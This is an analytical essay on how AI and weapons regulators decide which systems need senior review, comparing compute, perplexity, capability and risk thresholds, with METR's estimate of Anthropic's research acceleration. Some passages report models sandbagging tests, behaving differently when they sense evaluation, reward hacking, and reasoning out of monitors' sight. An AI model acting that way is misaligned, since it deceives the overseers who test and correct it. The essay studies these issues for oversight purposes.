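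In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure. Kaplan attributes recent progress more to better algorithms than to larger runs, and thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run, even with no limit on the pace of its research.

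The totals include reinforcement learning, according to the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose clarification backslashN (2026) relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*. California's count also includes reinforcement learning. If the totals are below 10²⁶ by that count, most of the year's Claude models are not "frontier models" under SB 53, and the law requires no transparency report for them.

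The word "most" allows exceptions, however. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, the Mythos and Fable families, may well have used more compute. A single run above the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. The figures therefore show that a model can advance the frontier and stay outside the definition, but not that the strongest Claude model falls outside California's law.

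This is a serious problem for compute as a filter. If the filter picks out too many models, officials can release some after a short look, but they cannot correct for a dangerous model it misses, because nobody has looked at it. Heim and Koessler's practical points mostly still hold, since Anthropic's engineers knew their totals in advance and could prove them from their records. But outside verification looks harder than it did. According to McCandlish, people had generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic's models took, so an outsider without those records could have put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. backslashN sees a further difficulty for proposed international agreements that would monitor only the largest computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough to train a dangerous model.

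Hooker would replace the fixed number with a threshold that changes as the field does, such as one covering the top few percent of models by compute, and would combine compute with other measures of risk. Such a threshold wouldn't go out of date in the same way. But developers would find it harder to know before training whether the law applied, because that would depend on what their competitors were doing, and the threshold would still miss a model that reached the frontier with little compute. The Commission can address that case directly by using its power to designate smaller models, but only if somebody notices the model.

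Another option is to lower the threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a federal law for models above 10²⁵ FLOP whose developers earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November that 10²⁵ is about a hundred times below the leading models and would burden smaller developers, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported. His comparison with leading models looks weak, because Anthropic's own figures put most of its 2026 models below 10²⁶ FLOP, or less than ten times the proposed threshold. The revenue and spending tests, at least in the June version, address much of the concern about smaller developers.

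A lower threshold will also go out of date. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, a threshold set ten times lower will cover models of that ability for a little over two years longer.

### Measuring how well a model predicts

To account for better algorithms, a regulator could measure the results of training instead of its inputs. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity for this purpose. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before.

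Suppose that a text has four tokens, and that a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256. The fourth root of that is 1/4, and perplexity is the inverse, 4. A model that always split its probability evenly among four tokens, including the correct one, would have the same perplexity. A better model would have a lower perplexity. With probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, for example, the product is 1/32 and the perplexity is about 2.4. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, here 1.39 for the first model and 0.87 for the second, and call it log-perplexity, cross-entropy loss or pretraining loss.

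OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a held-out portion of its own code, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the independent evaluator METR. The loss was 0.904 for GPT-4o in 2024, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model OpenAI had not released, 机器之心 reported. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.5 to 2.1.

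Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 (a perplexity of about 2), but does not know what they will be. OpenAI may reach that range soon. Cotra and Denain found that its figure has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times faster than before. At that rate, going from 0.732 to 0.70 would take about two and a half months.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal that developers commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of such a milestone is a successor to the present method of reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In a review gate, perplexity would be the trigger and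 the milestone would be the standard of approval. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week later OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step up.

Perplexity is attractive because it improves when a developer finds a better algorithm, even if compute stays the same. It also covers a wide range of abilities in one number, and might give warning of some that nobody has thought to test for. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning and most tests of dangerous abilities, though they already know the compute when training starts.

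Perplexity is hard to compare across companies, which complicates setting a common limit. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity without making their predictions better. Suppose that two models both give the word "harbormaster" a probability of 1/16. One treats it as a single token and has a perplexity of 16. The other splits it into "harbor" and "master", gives each half a probability of 1/4, and has a perplexity of 4, even though its prediction is no better. Measuring per character on a shared text would remove the difference, but the text would have to stay out of every company's training data.

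### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan responded on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own losses. Kaplan called the measure an excellent research tool but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning entirely. 机器之心 gives Anthropic's comparison of four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability into one score:

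| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Loss also did not track capability across three successive Claude Sonnet models, which each had a loss of 0.279 while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and concluded from its graph that pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress in between must have come from later training. A perplexity limit would have detected little of that progress.

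Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. For example, they could change how they wind down the last part of pretraining, which wouldn't hurt the finished product because customers don't pay for low perplexity. To get a lower capability score, however, a company would have to sell a worse model or lie about it.

The third objection is that a limit that kept companies from improving pretraining would lead them to put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan thinks is more dangerous. A badly designed reward can teach a model to chase the score instead of doing the task. As evidence, Anthropic compared four Claude models that went through later training together. In automated tests for misaligned behavior, where lower is better, scores improved with size, from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest,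 Fable 5.2.

Four models are thin support for such a large claim. Kaplan also acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was the model most aware that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved better partly for that reason. OpenAI worries, by contrast, that a model with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, which leaves monitors unable to read it. Kaplan concedes that this is happening but expects the monitoring models to improve as well. The first two objections are much better founded than the third, and they are enough to rule out perplexity as the only trigger.

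Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. Developers would also track how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but a developer can't determine any of them from its chip purchases.

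## Capability thresholds and how a company decides that one is crossed

Training compute and perplexity are indirect measures of the abilities people worry about, such as helping someone grow a dangerous virus or break into a power grid. The leading companies' safety frameworks start from those abilities.

A capability threshold has the form "if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place before Z." X might be helping an amateur grow a virus, Y filters that block the relevant questions, and Z public release. In a review modeled on the Pentagon's, X is the trigger, Y is the standard for approval, and Z is the step that requires approval.

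OpenAI requires safeguards at different stages for different levels of capability. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a "High" capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a "Critical" capability as one that could open unprecedented new pathways. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a High capability until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. A model with a Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

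Anthropic's policy used to be stricter. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it reached a new level of ability without adequate safeguards, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations alone. Crossing a threshold now commits Anthropic to specific safety work and published analysis, but in most circumstances it doesn't stop a release.

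### The thresholds in force

Anthropic last revised its thresholds in July 2026, while OpenAI's date from April 2025. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026. According to the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, that update merged automated AI research with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

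| | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known weapons: significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use one with catastrophic potential. Novel weapons: replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | No threshold | Replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress |
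| OpenAI | High: give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. Critical: enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or complete the whole process without people | High: automate entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without people | High: have the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automate AI research |
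| Google DeepMind (September 2025 wording) | Give people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, or substantially accelerate AI progress beyond its historical rate |

Anthropic tests its models for hacking ability and adds safeguards, but no stated level of that ability triggers the tests or the safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) reports a set of hacking tests for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both released in September. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the one on general release, blocks some harmless requests because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic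 enough on their own, but still finds the lack of a cyber threshold odd.

OpenAI's cyber thresholds are the closest to the directive's trigger. They describe what a model can do from start to finish without human help, and testers can check for that ability without estimating how many attacks will follow.

Google DeepMind's biological and cyber thresholds describe an amount of added harm, even though the company calls them Critical Capability Levels. Expected harm is the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a model raises a would-be attacker's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, and a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. The added expected harm is 20 deaths if there is one would-be attacker and 1,000 if there are 50. The model's ability is the same in both cases, so Google cannot decide whether the model crosses the threshold without also estimating how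 many people want to carry out such an attack.

Other thresholds depend on how much a model helps. Testers could give a hard laboratory exercise to two groups of students, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. They still have to decide how much help counts as "significant" or "meaningful", and what baseline to use. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for novel weapons. These fixed dates keep a model's measured help from shrinking just because rival models have become equally helpful.

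Anthropic has a threshold based on the pace of progress rather than the abilities of any single model. A comparable rule at the Pentagon would require senior review once the department was inventing new weapons twice as fast as before.

### From test results to a decision

Before testing, a company has to decide which abilities need a threshold. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, OpenAI requires a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Thezvi objects that these criteria cover only dangers that someone can already name and measure.

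The company then chooses tests to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic originally specified its tests in advance, but stopped in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often, and because a fixed list might miss new dangers or trigger safeguards too early. A test also becomes less informative once a model gets nearly everything right, because the score then shows only that the model's ability is at or above the top of the scale. This had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability by August 2026, as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for METR, also concludes that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

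The testers next have to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. Testers who try once will probably see it fail. If they try ten times, they have a 40% chance of seeing at least one success, and if they try a hundred times, more than 99%. Better instructions and tools can also raise the model's success rate. Anthropic's early policy set aside 1% of compute for this work, but since 2024 the company has aimed to match the effort it expects from potential attackers. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR found a commitment to elicitation in seven companies' policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

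A model that recognizes a test might also deliberately do badly on it. OpenAI lists this behavior, known as sandbagging, among the risks it is still working out how to measure. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, awareness of being tested appeared to shape something the model did, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the behavior. The figure shows that testers can't assume a model will mistake a test for real use. It isn't evidence that Mythos hid any dangerous skill, because the audits examined its conduct rather than its capabilities.

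Companies also need a margin, because a model that falls just short of a threshold may have a successor that crosses it before the next round of tests. Anthropic used to set its margin in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. It wanted a sixfold margin and new tests after every fourfold increase. If a model barely passed, its effective compute could therefore grow fourfold and still be short of the threshold by a factor of 1.5. In 2024 Anthropic replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates, because it judged the science of testing too immature for a precise figure. Google DeepMind (2025) relies on early-warning tests and applies some safeguards before a model reaches a threshold.

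Specialists then weigh this evidence, and senior people decide. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The review of Google DeepMind's framework criticizes the company for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

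A company's judgment about a threshold can rest on weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of its own staff, which METR thought gave little information about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions unreliably.

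The evidence is often inconclusive, and the outcome then depends on the burden of proof. From October 2024, Anthropic required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below a threshold, so doubt counted against the model. OpenAI treated doubt similarly in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, an upcoming model. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold.

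In September, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone make a known biological or chemical weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. It held this judgment "with some uncertainty" but did not count the uncertainty against the model, and gave the general-release version the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. If a company thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a model has crossed a threshold, it will treat the threshold as crossed under a "cannot rule out" rule, but probably not under a rule based on its best guess.

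### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet this threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost. The other, which Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration", has several conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double the normal pace.
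- The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation of research or engineering must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff or more chips.
- If the trend continues, further acceleration must seem likely.

Doubling the pace of progress means fitting two years' growth into one, and each year's growth multiplies the last. In Anthropic's example, compute triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve that, since twice as much research doesn't always produce twice as much progress.

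Anthropic has had trouble wording this definition and revised it in April and again in July. The July version excludes cases in which progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be much slower without AI. For example, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if a chip shortage cancelled out everything AI adds to research, because the threshold is meant to identify the start of a process in which AI improves AI faster and faster.

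Under the definition, Anthropic has to determine that the doubling is happening or on its way, but AI's role in it only has to be plausible.

### The August report and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk from automated research as "low". In the public version, Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025, but it thought AI had been key to sustaining the faster trend.

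METR read a more detailed private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that it was plausible "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. With the ninefold baseline in Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean 76-fold growth in a year and a factor of 2 would mean 81-fold, a difference too small for any measurement of AI progress to detect.

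"Less than a factor of 2" was literally true of the estimate, but METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not.

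### METR's own estimate

METR published a broader study on the same day, November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

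METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score that Kaplan also used in the argument about perplexity:

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
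|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR suggests that the drop to 1.4 may mean that the figures for Anthropic's earlier progress are too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

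METR also had to judge whether AI caused the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, so AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

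These findings come close to meeting every condition of the acceleration test, but the ranges extend well above and below two. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers, while the policy refers to AI's capabilities as a whole. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thought the same findings clearly met the test. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, published the day after the findings, Cotra (2026) argued that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

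Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement, because Anthropic made extensive use of its right to remove non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it withheld confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how AI accelerates research could help competitors do the same. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to describe in general terms what was missing, including forecasts of future models' scores. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so publishing it all might not have produced agreement.

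### A decision based on expected progress

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so US law required it to describe the risks to investors. Zinner compared how successive versions of the resulting filing presented Anthropic's decision about the threshold. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, added that this had happened before, and that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.

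In the next amendment, on November 10, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It said explicitly that it had not based the decision on what it had observed from current models.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, its newest model, is dated a day earlier. In it, the company wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers. The two documents are compatible, because the system card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. But someone who read only the system card would have got the wrong impression. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

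Without the words "or expect" in the policy, Anthropic would have had to wait for a trend in model scores. Researchers can score a model only after they finish it, and a trend requires several models. By then, the accelerated research behind those models is months old. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". If an expectation is enough to meet the threshold, safeguards can start before the dangerous period does, much as the old sixfold margin was supposed to ensure.

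The drawback is that nobody outside the company can check the forecast. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. A reader of the filing could not tell an overcautious forecast from a well-founded one. Anthropic had little obvious incentive to exaggerate, since the announcement drew attention to a risk just as the company was courting investors. But a company that wanted to avoid the threshold could use the same freedom to forecast slower progress.

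Several of Anthropic's plans apply once the threshold is met. The company is to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research and more systematic checks of what its models are inclined to do. If the public version of a risk report covering such capable models leaves out important evidence, at least one outside expert must review the report. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models.

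### Abilities that nobody designed

If reviewers doubt what the army says about whether its loitering munition will choose which tanks to attack, they can read the requirements and the design before the first prototype flies. Flight tests may show that the munition chooses targets badly, but they are unlikely to reveal that it chooses targets when nobody planned for it to.

An AI model can gain a dangerous ability that nobody asked for, because the skills it uses to find and fix software flaws also help it exploit them.

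If the army wrongly decides that its munition is semi-autonomous, it has misread either the directive or its own design, and a careful lawyer can find the error in the documents. The error is harder to find when a company wrongly decides that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because the test results will look just like those of a model that does lack it until someone tries harder to elicit the ability.

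Because Anthropic uses expectations about future models, it decides earlier, at about the point where the Pentagon holds its first round of review and before either the munition or the model exists. The Pentagon's officials review a design that engineers intend to follow, so they can ask the army to change it so that an operator must choose each tank. Anthropic has only a trend that it expects to continue. It can decide how fast to train its next models, but it has no design from which to remove an unwanted ability.

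## Triggering on what a system does rather than on how risky it is

The directive and most capability thresholds leave out the probability that a system will cause a disaster. Other industries use that probability directly. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*).

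### The case for leaving risk out of the trigger

Aviation can use such a figure because it has decades of records. A new kind of weapon has no records, and producing them through testing is slow. If a munition has a chance q of attacking the wrong object each time, the chance that it makes no mistakes in n attacks is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/q. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 attacks in a row without an error. Simulated attacks are cheaper than real ones, but they test the weapon only in situations that the programmers thought to include.

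The shortage is worse for frontier AI. Koessler and colleagues point out that past incidents provide little data, so risk estimates have to rely on modeling and expert judgment. The relevant facts are also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might misuse them.

A trigger based on what a weapon does can be applied without knowing how often the weapon fails, so senior officials can review it before anything has gone wrong. Engineers could also estimate its risk at that stage, but the estimate would be mostly guesswork.

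The best argument for a functional trigger is that it removes an incentive to underestimate risk. A tank-hunting munition goes to the three officials however safe its makers think it is. Under a risk trigger, a program's own risk estimate determines whether anyone senior checks that estimate, so an overoptimistic program can skip the review that would have exposed its optimism. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could exploit the uncertainty in risk estimates to get the results they want, "with an added veneer of plausibility". Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI*, makes the broader complaint that frontier AI companies keep considerable power to define both the risks and the terms of their own scrutiny.

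Under the directive, the service that owns a weapon normally decides whether it is exempt from review, so some self-judgment remains. When the 2023 version came out, Human Rights Watch (2023) asked for clarity about who decides that a weapon needs review. But outsiders can check a claim about what a weapon does against its requirements, whereas they would have to redo the analysis to check an "Improbable" rating.

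Some disagreements about autonomous weapons would also remain even with perfect data. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview from the time of the Anthropic dispute, Michael Horowitz told Schneider that the ethical objections are not very persuasive if a weapon hits its target more reliably than an exhausted 18-year-old and a human remains responsible. He thought the typical worried AI researcher objects to a machine deciding who lives or dies. A better accuracy figure would matter a lot to Horowitz but very little to that researcher. A trigger based on what a system does sends the question to officials with the authority to make policy, so that an engineer's probability estimate doesn't settle it by default.

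Risk thresholds also involve policy judgments, because nobody can derive an acceptable level of risk from accident records alone. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country.

A functional trigger can also outlast the technology it was written for. In a CSIS paper, Gregory Allen stresses that the directive's definition depends only on whether a weapon selects and engages targets, so the old Harpy drone counts as autonomous even though it needs no machine learning. A trigger based on whether a weapon is "AI-enabled" would be much harder to apply. Allen asks whether using machine learning to improve one of the F-35 fighter's many sensors would make the whole program AI-enabled.

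### What it catches and what it misses

A functional trigger catches some systems that could hardly hurt anyone. Suppose an interceptor patrols an empty stretch of ocean and shoots down only enemy drones. It needs senior review because it picks its own targets, uses lethal force and has no operator watching it. Capability thresholds have the same weakness. Koessler and colleagues think companies focus on whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and pay too little attention to how likely that is. The threshold may then be too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or society may have improved its defenses.

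Missing a dangerous system is usually worse than reviewing a safe one. Horowitz gave Schneider the example of a homing missile that a pilot fires at an enemy radar. Horowitz calls the missile semi-autonomous, so it doesn't need senior review, but the radar it finds might be on the roof of a school or hospital.

Horowitz, the official who oversaw the rewriting of the directive, is more worried about software that isn't a weapon. The Maven Smart System is a dashboard that combines intelligence for senior commanders and may give them increasingly specific recommendations. Horowitz fears that they will trust such tools too much. An officer who had to approve 300 recommended targets in a ten-hour shift would have two minutes for each one. Nominally, a person would have selected every target, and the weapons could all be semi-autonomous, so the strikes would not trigger the directive's review.

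Defenders of the directive could fairly reply that no single rule has to catch every danger and a different rule should cover decision-support software, but this works only if someone writes that other rule. Horowitz notes that the procedures, training and incentives that apply to troops in the field don't necessarily apply to senior leaders.

The trigger also treats autonomy as a yes-or-no matter when it is one of degree. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser, make this point in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026). They see autonomy as a spectrum that depends on both the technology and how people choose to use it, so the useful question about a weapon is "How autonomous is it?"

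In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. The operator selected the formation. If the drones search the area for individual tanks that may have belonged to it, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a specific target group, and it becomes less clear as the tanks drive farther apart.

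The fact that autonomy is a spectrum is a good reason to object to the wording of the definition, but a weaker reason to object to having a trigger. Speed is a spectrum too, and a speed limit still has to be a number. Either the three officials review a weapon or they don't, so someone has to draw a line, and two nearly identical weapons will sometimes fall on opposite sides of it.

More thresholds would make the jump in scrutiny at each one smaller. Koessler and colleagues describe industries that use two risk thresholds. Above the higher one, the risk is unacceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Pentagon could grade autonomy similarly, with the working group checking weapons in the middle of the spectrum and the three officials reviewing only the most autonomous ones.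 However, this would add a second boundary to argue about.

### A trigger as a screening test

A trigger selects systems for closer review, as a medical screening test selects patients for closer examination. Its sensitivity is the share of dangerous systems it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe systems it does not flag.

In an illustrative example, 5 out of 100 systems are dangerous, meaning that they will cause a serious accident unless a review prevents it. A trigger with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity sends, on average, 4.5 of the dangerous systems (5 × 0.9) and 19 of the safe ones (95 × 0.2) to review. Only about one review in five is of a dangerous system, but of the 76.5 systems that skip review, on average only 0.5 are dangerous, or fewer than 1 in 100.

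Whether the 19 extra reviews are worth it depends on what a review costs and what it can prevent. Reviewing a system pays when

p × e × L > c

where p is the chance that the system is dangerous, e is the chance that a review prevents the harm, L is the loss if the harm happens, and c is the cost of the review, including delay. If a review costs $2 million and has a 50% chance of preventing a $500 million loss, it pays whenever p is above 0.8%. Among the systems that the trigger catches, p is about 19%. Among the rest it is about 0.65%, just too low. Reviewing those 76.5 systems as well would cost $153 million and prevent $125 million in expected losses.

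At a loss of $50 billion, a review would be worth its cost whenever the chance of danger was above 1 in 12,500, so by this formula officials should review everything. False alarms therefore matter less for frontier AI models than for drones if the models could cause much larger losses. But this holds only if the hundredth review is as good as the first. If reviewing all 100 systems left officials so little time that e fell from 50% to 20%, they would prevent one accident out of five. They would prevent 2.25 if they reviewed only the 23.5 systems that the trigger catches. A government that wants a more sensitive trigger may have to hire more reviewers first.

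The same method can compare a functional trigger with one based on developers' risk estimates. Suppose that honest estimates have 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which makes them better on both counts. Then suppose that developers underrate 40% of the dangerous systems that an honest estimate would have caught. With the $500 million loss, the results are:

| Trigger | Dangerous systems caught | Safe systems reviewed | Losses prevented, minus cost of reviews |
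|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 4.5 | 19 | $1.08 billion |
| Honest risk estimates | 4.75 | 4.75 | $1.17 billion |
| Risk estimates with 40% underrated | 2.85 | 4.75 | $0.70 billion |

A risk-based trigger works slightly better than a functional one if developers estimate risk honestly. The advantage is small because an unnecessary review does much less harm than a missed accident. The functional trigger does better once developers underrate more than about 8% of the dangerous systems they should have caught. An industry with good accident records and independent graders might stay below that figure, but a company grading its own newest model, with no record of similar models to go by, probably won't.

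### Using risk to decide where the trigger goes

Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. They would base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because testers can measure a model's abilities more reliably than its risk. Regulators or companies would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace the steps by which a model could lead to harm and look for the level of ability at which the risk becomes too high.

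Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a government will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that AI leads to a biological attack that would not otherwise have happened. It believes 20 groups a year will attempt such an attack. Each group must complete five steps, from the initial idea to the release of the weapon, and without AI has a 1 in a million chance of completing all five.

If a model doubles a group's chance of success at two of the steps, the group's overall chance rises fourfold, to 4 in a million. Across 20 groups, the model adds a yearly risk of 6 in 100,000, which is acceptable. If it doubles the chance at three steps, the overall chance rises eightfold and the added risk is 14 in 100,000, which is too much. The capability threshold is therefore "doubles a novice's chance of success at three of the five steps." Testers can check whether a model meets it without knowing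 how many groups exist, and the government can move the threshold when its intelligence about the groups changes.

The calculation is only as reliable as the guess of 20 groups and the assumption that the steps are independent. Koessler and colleagues therefore say that risk thresholds should not strictly determine capability thresholds. A company might leave a capability threshold unchanged because it has good reason to distrust the risk estimate. But risk estimates would help make thresholds for different dangers consistent, so that a company doesn't unknowingly accept ten times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological weapons.

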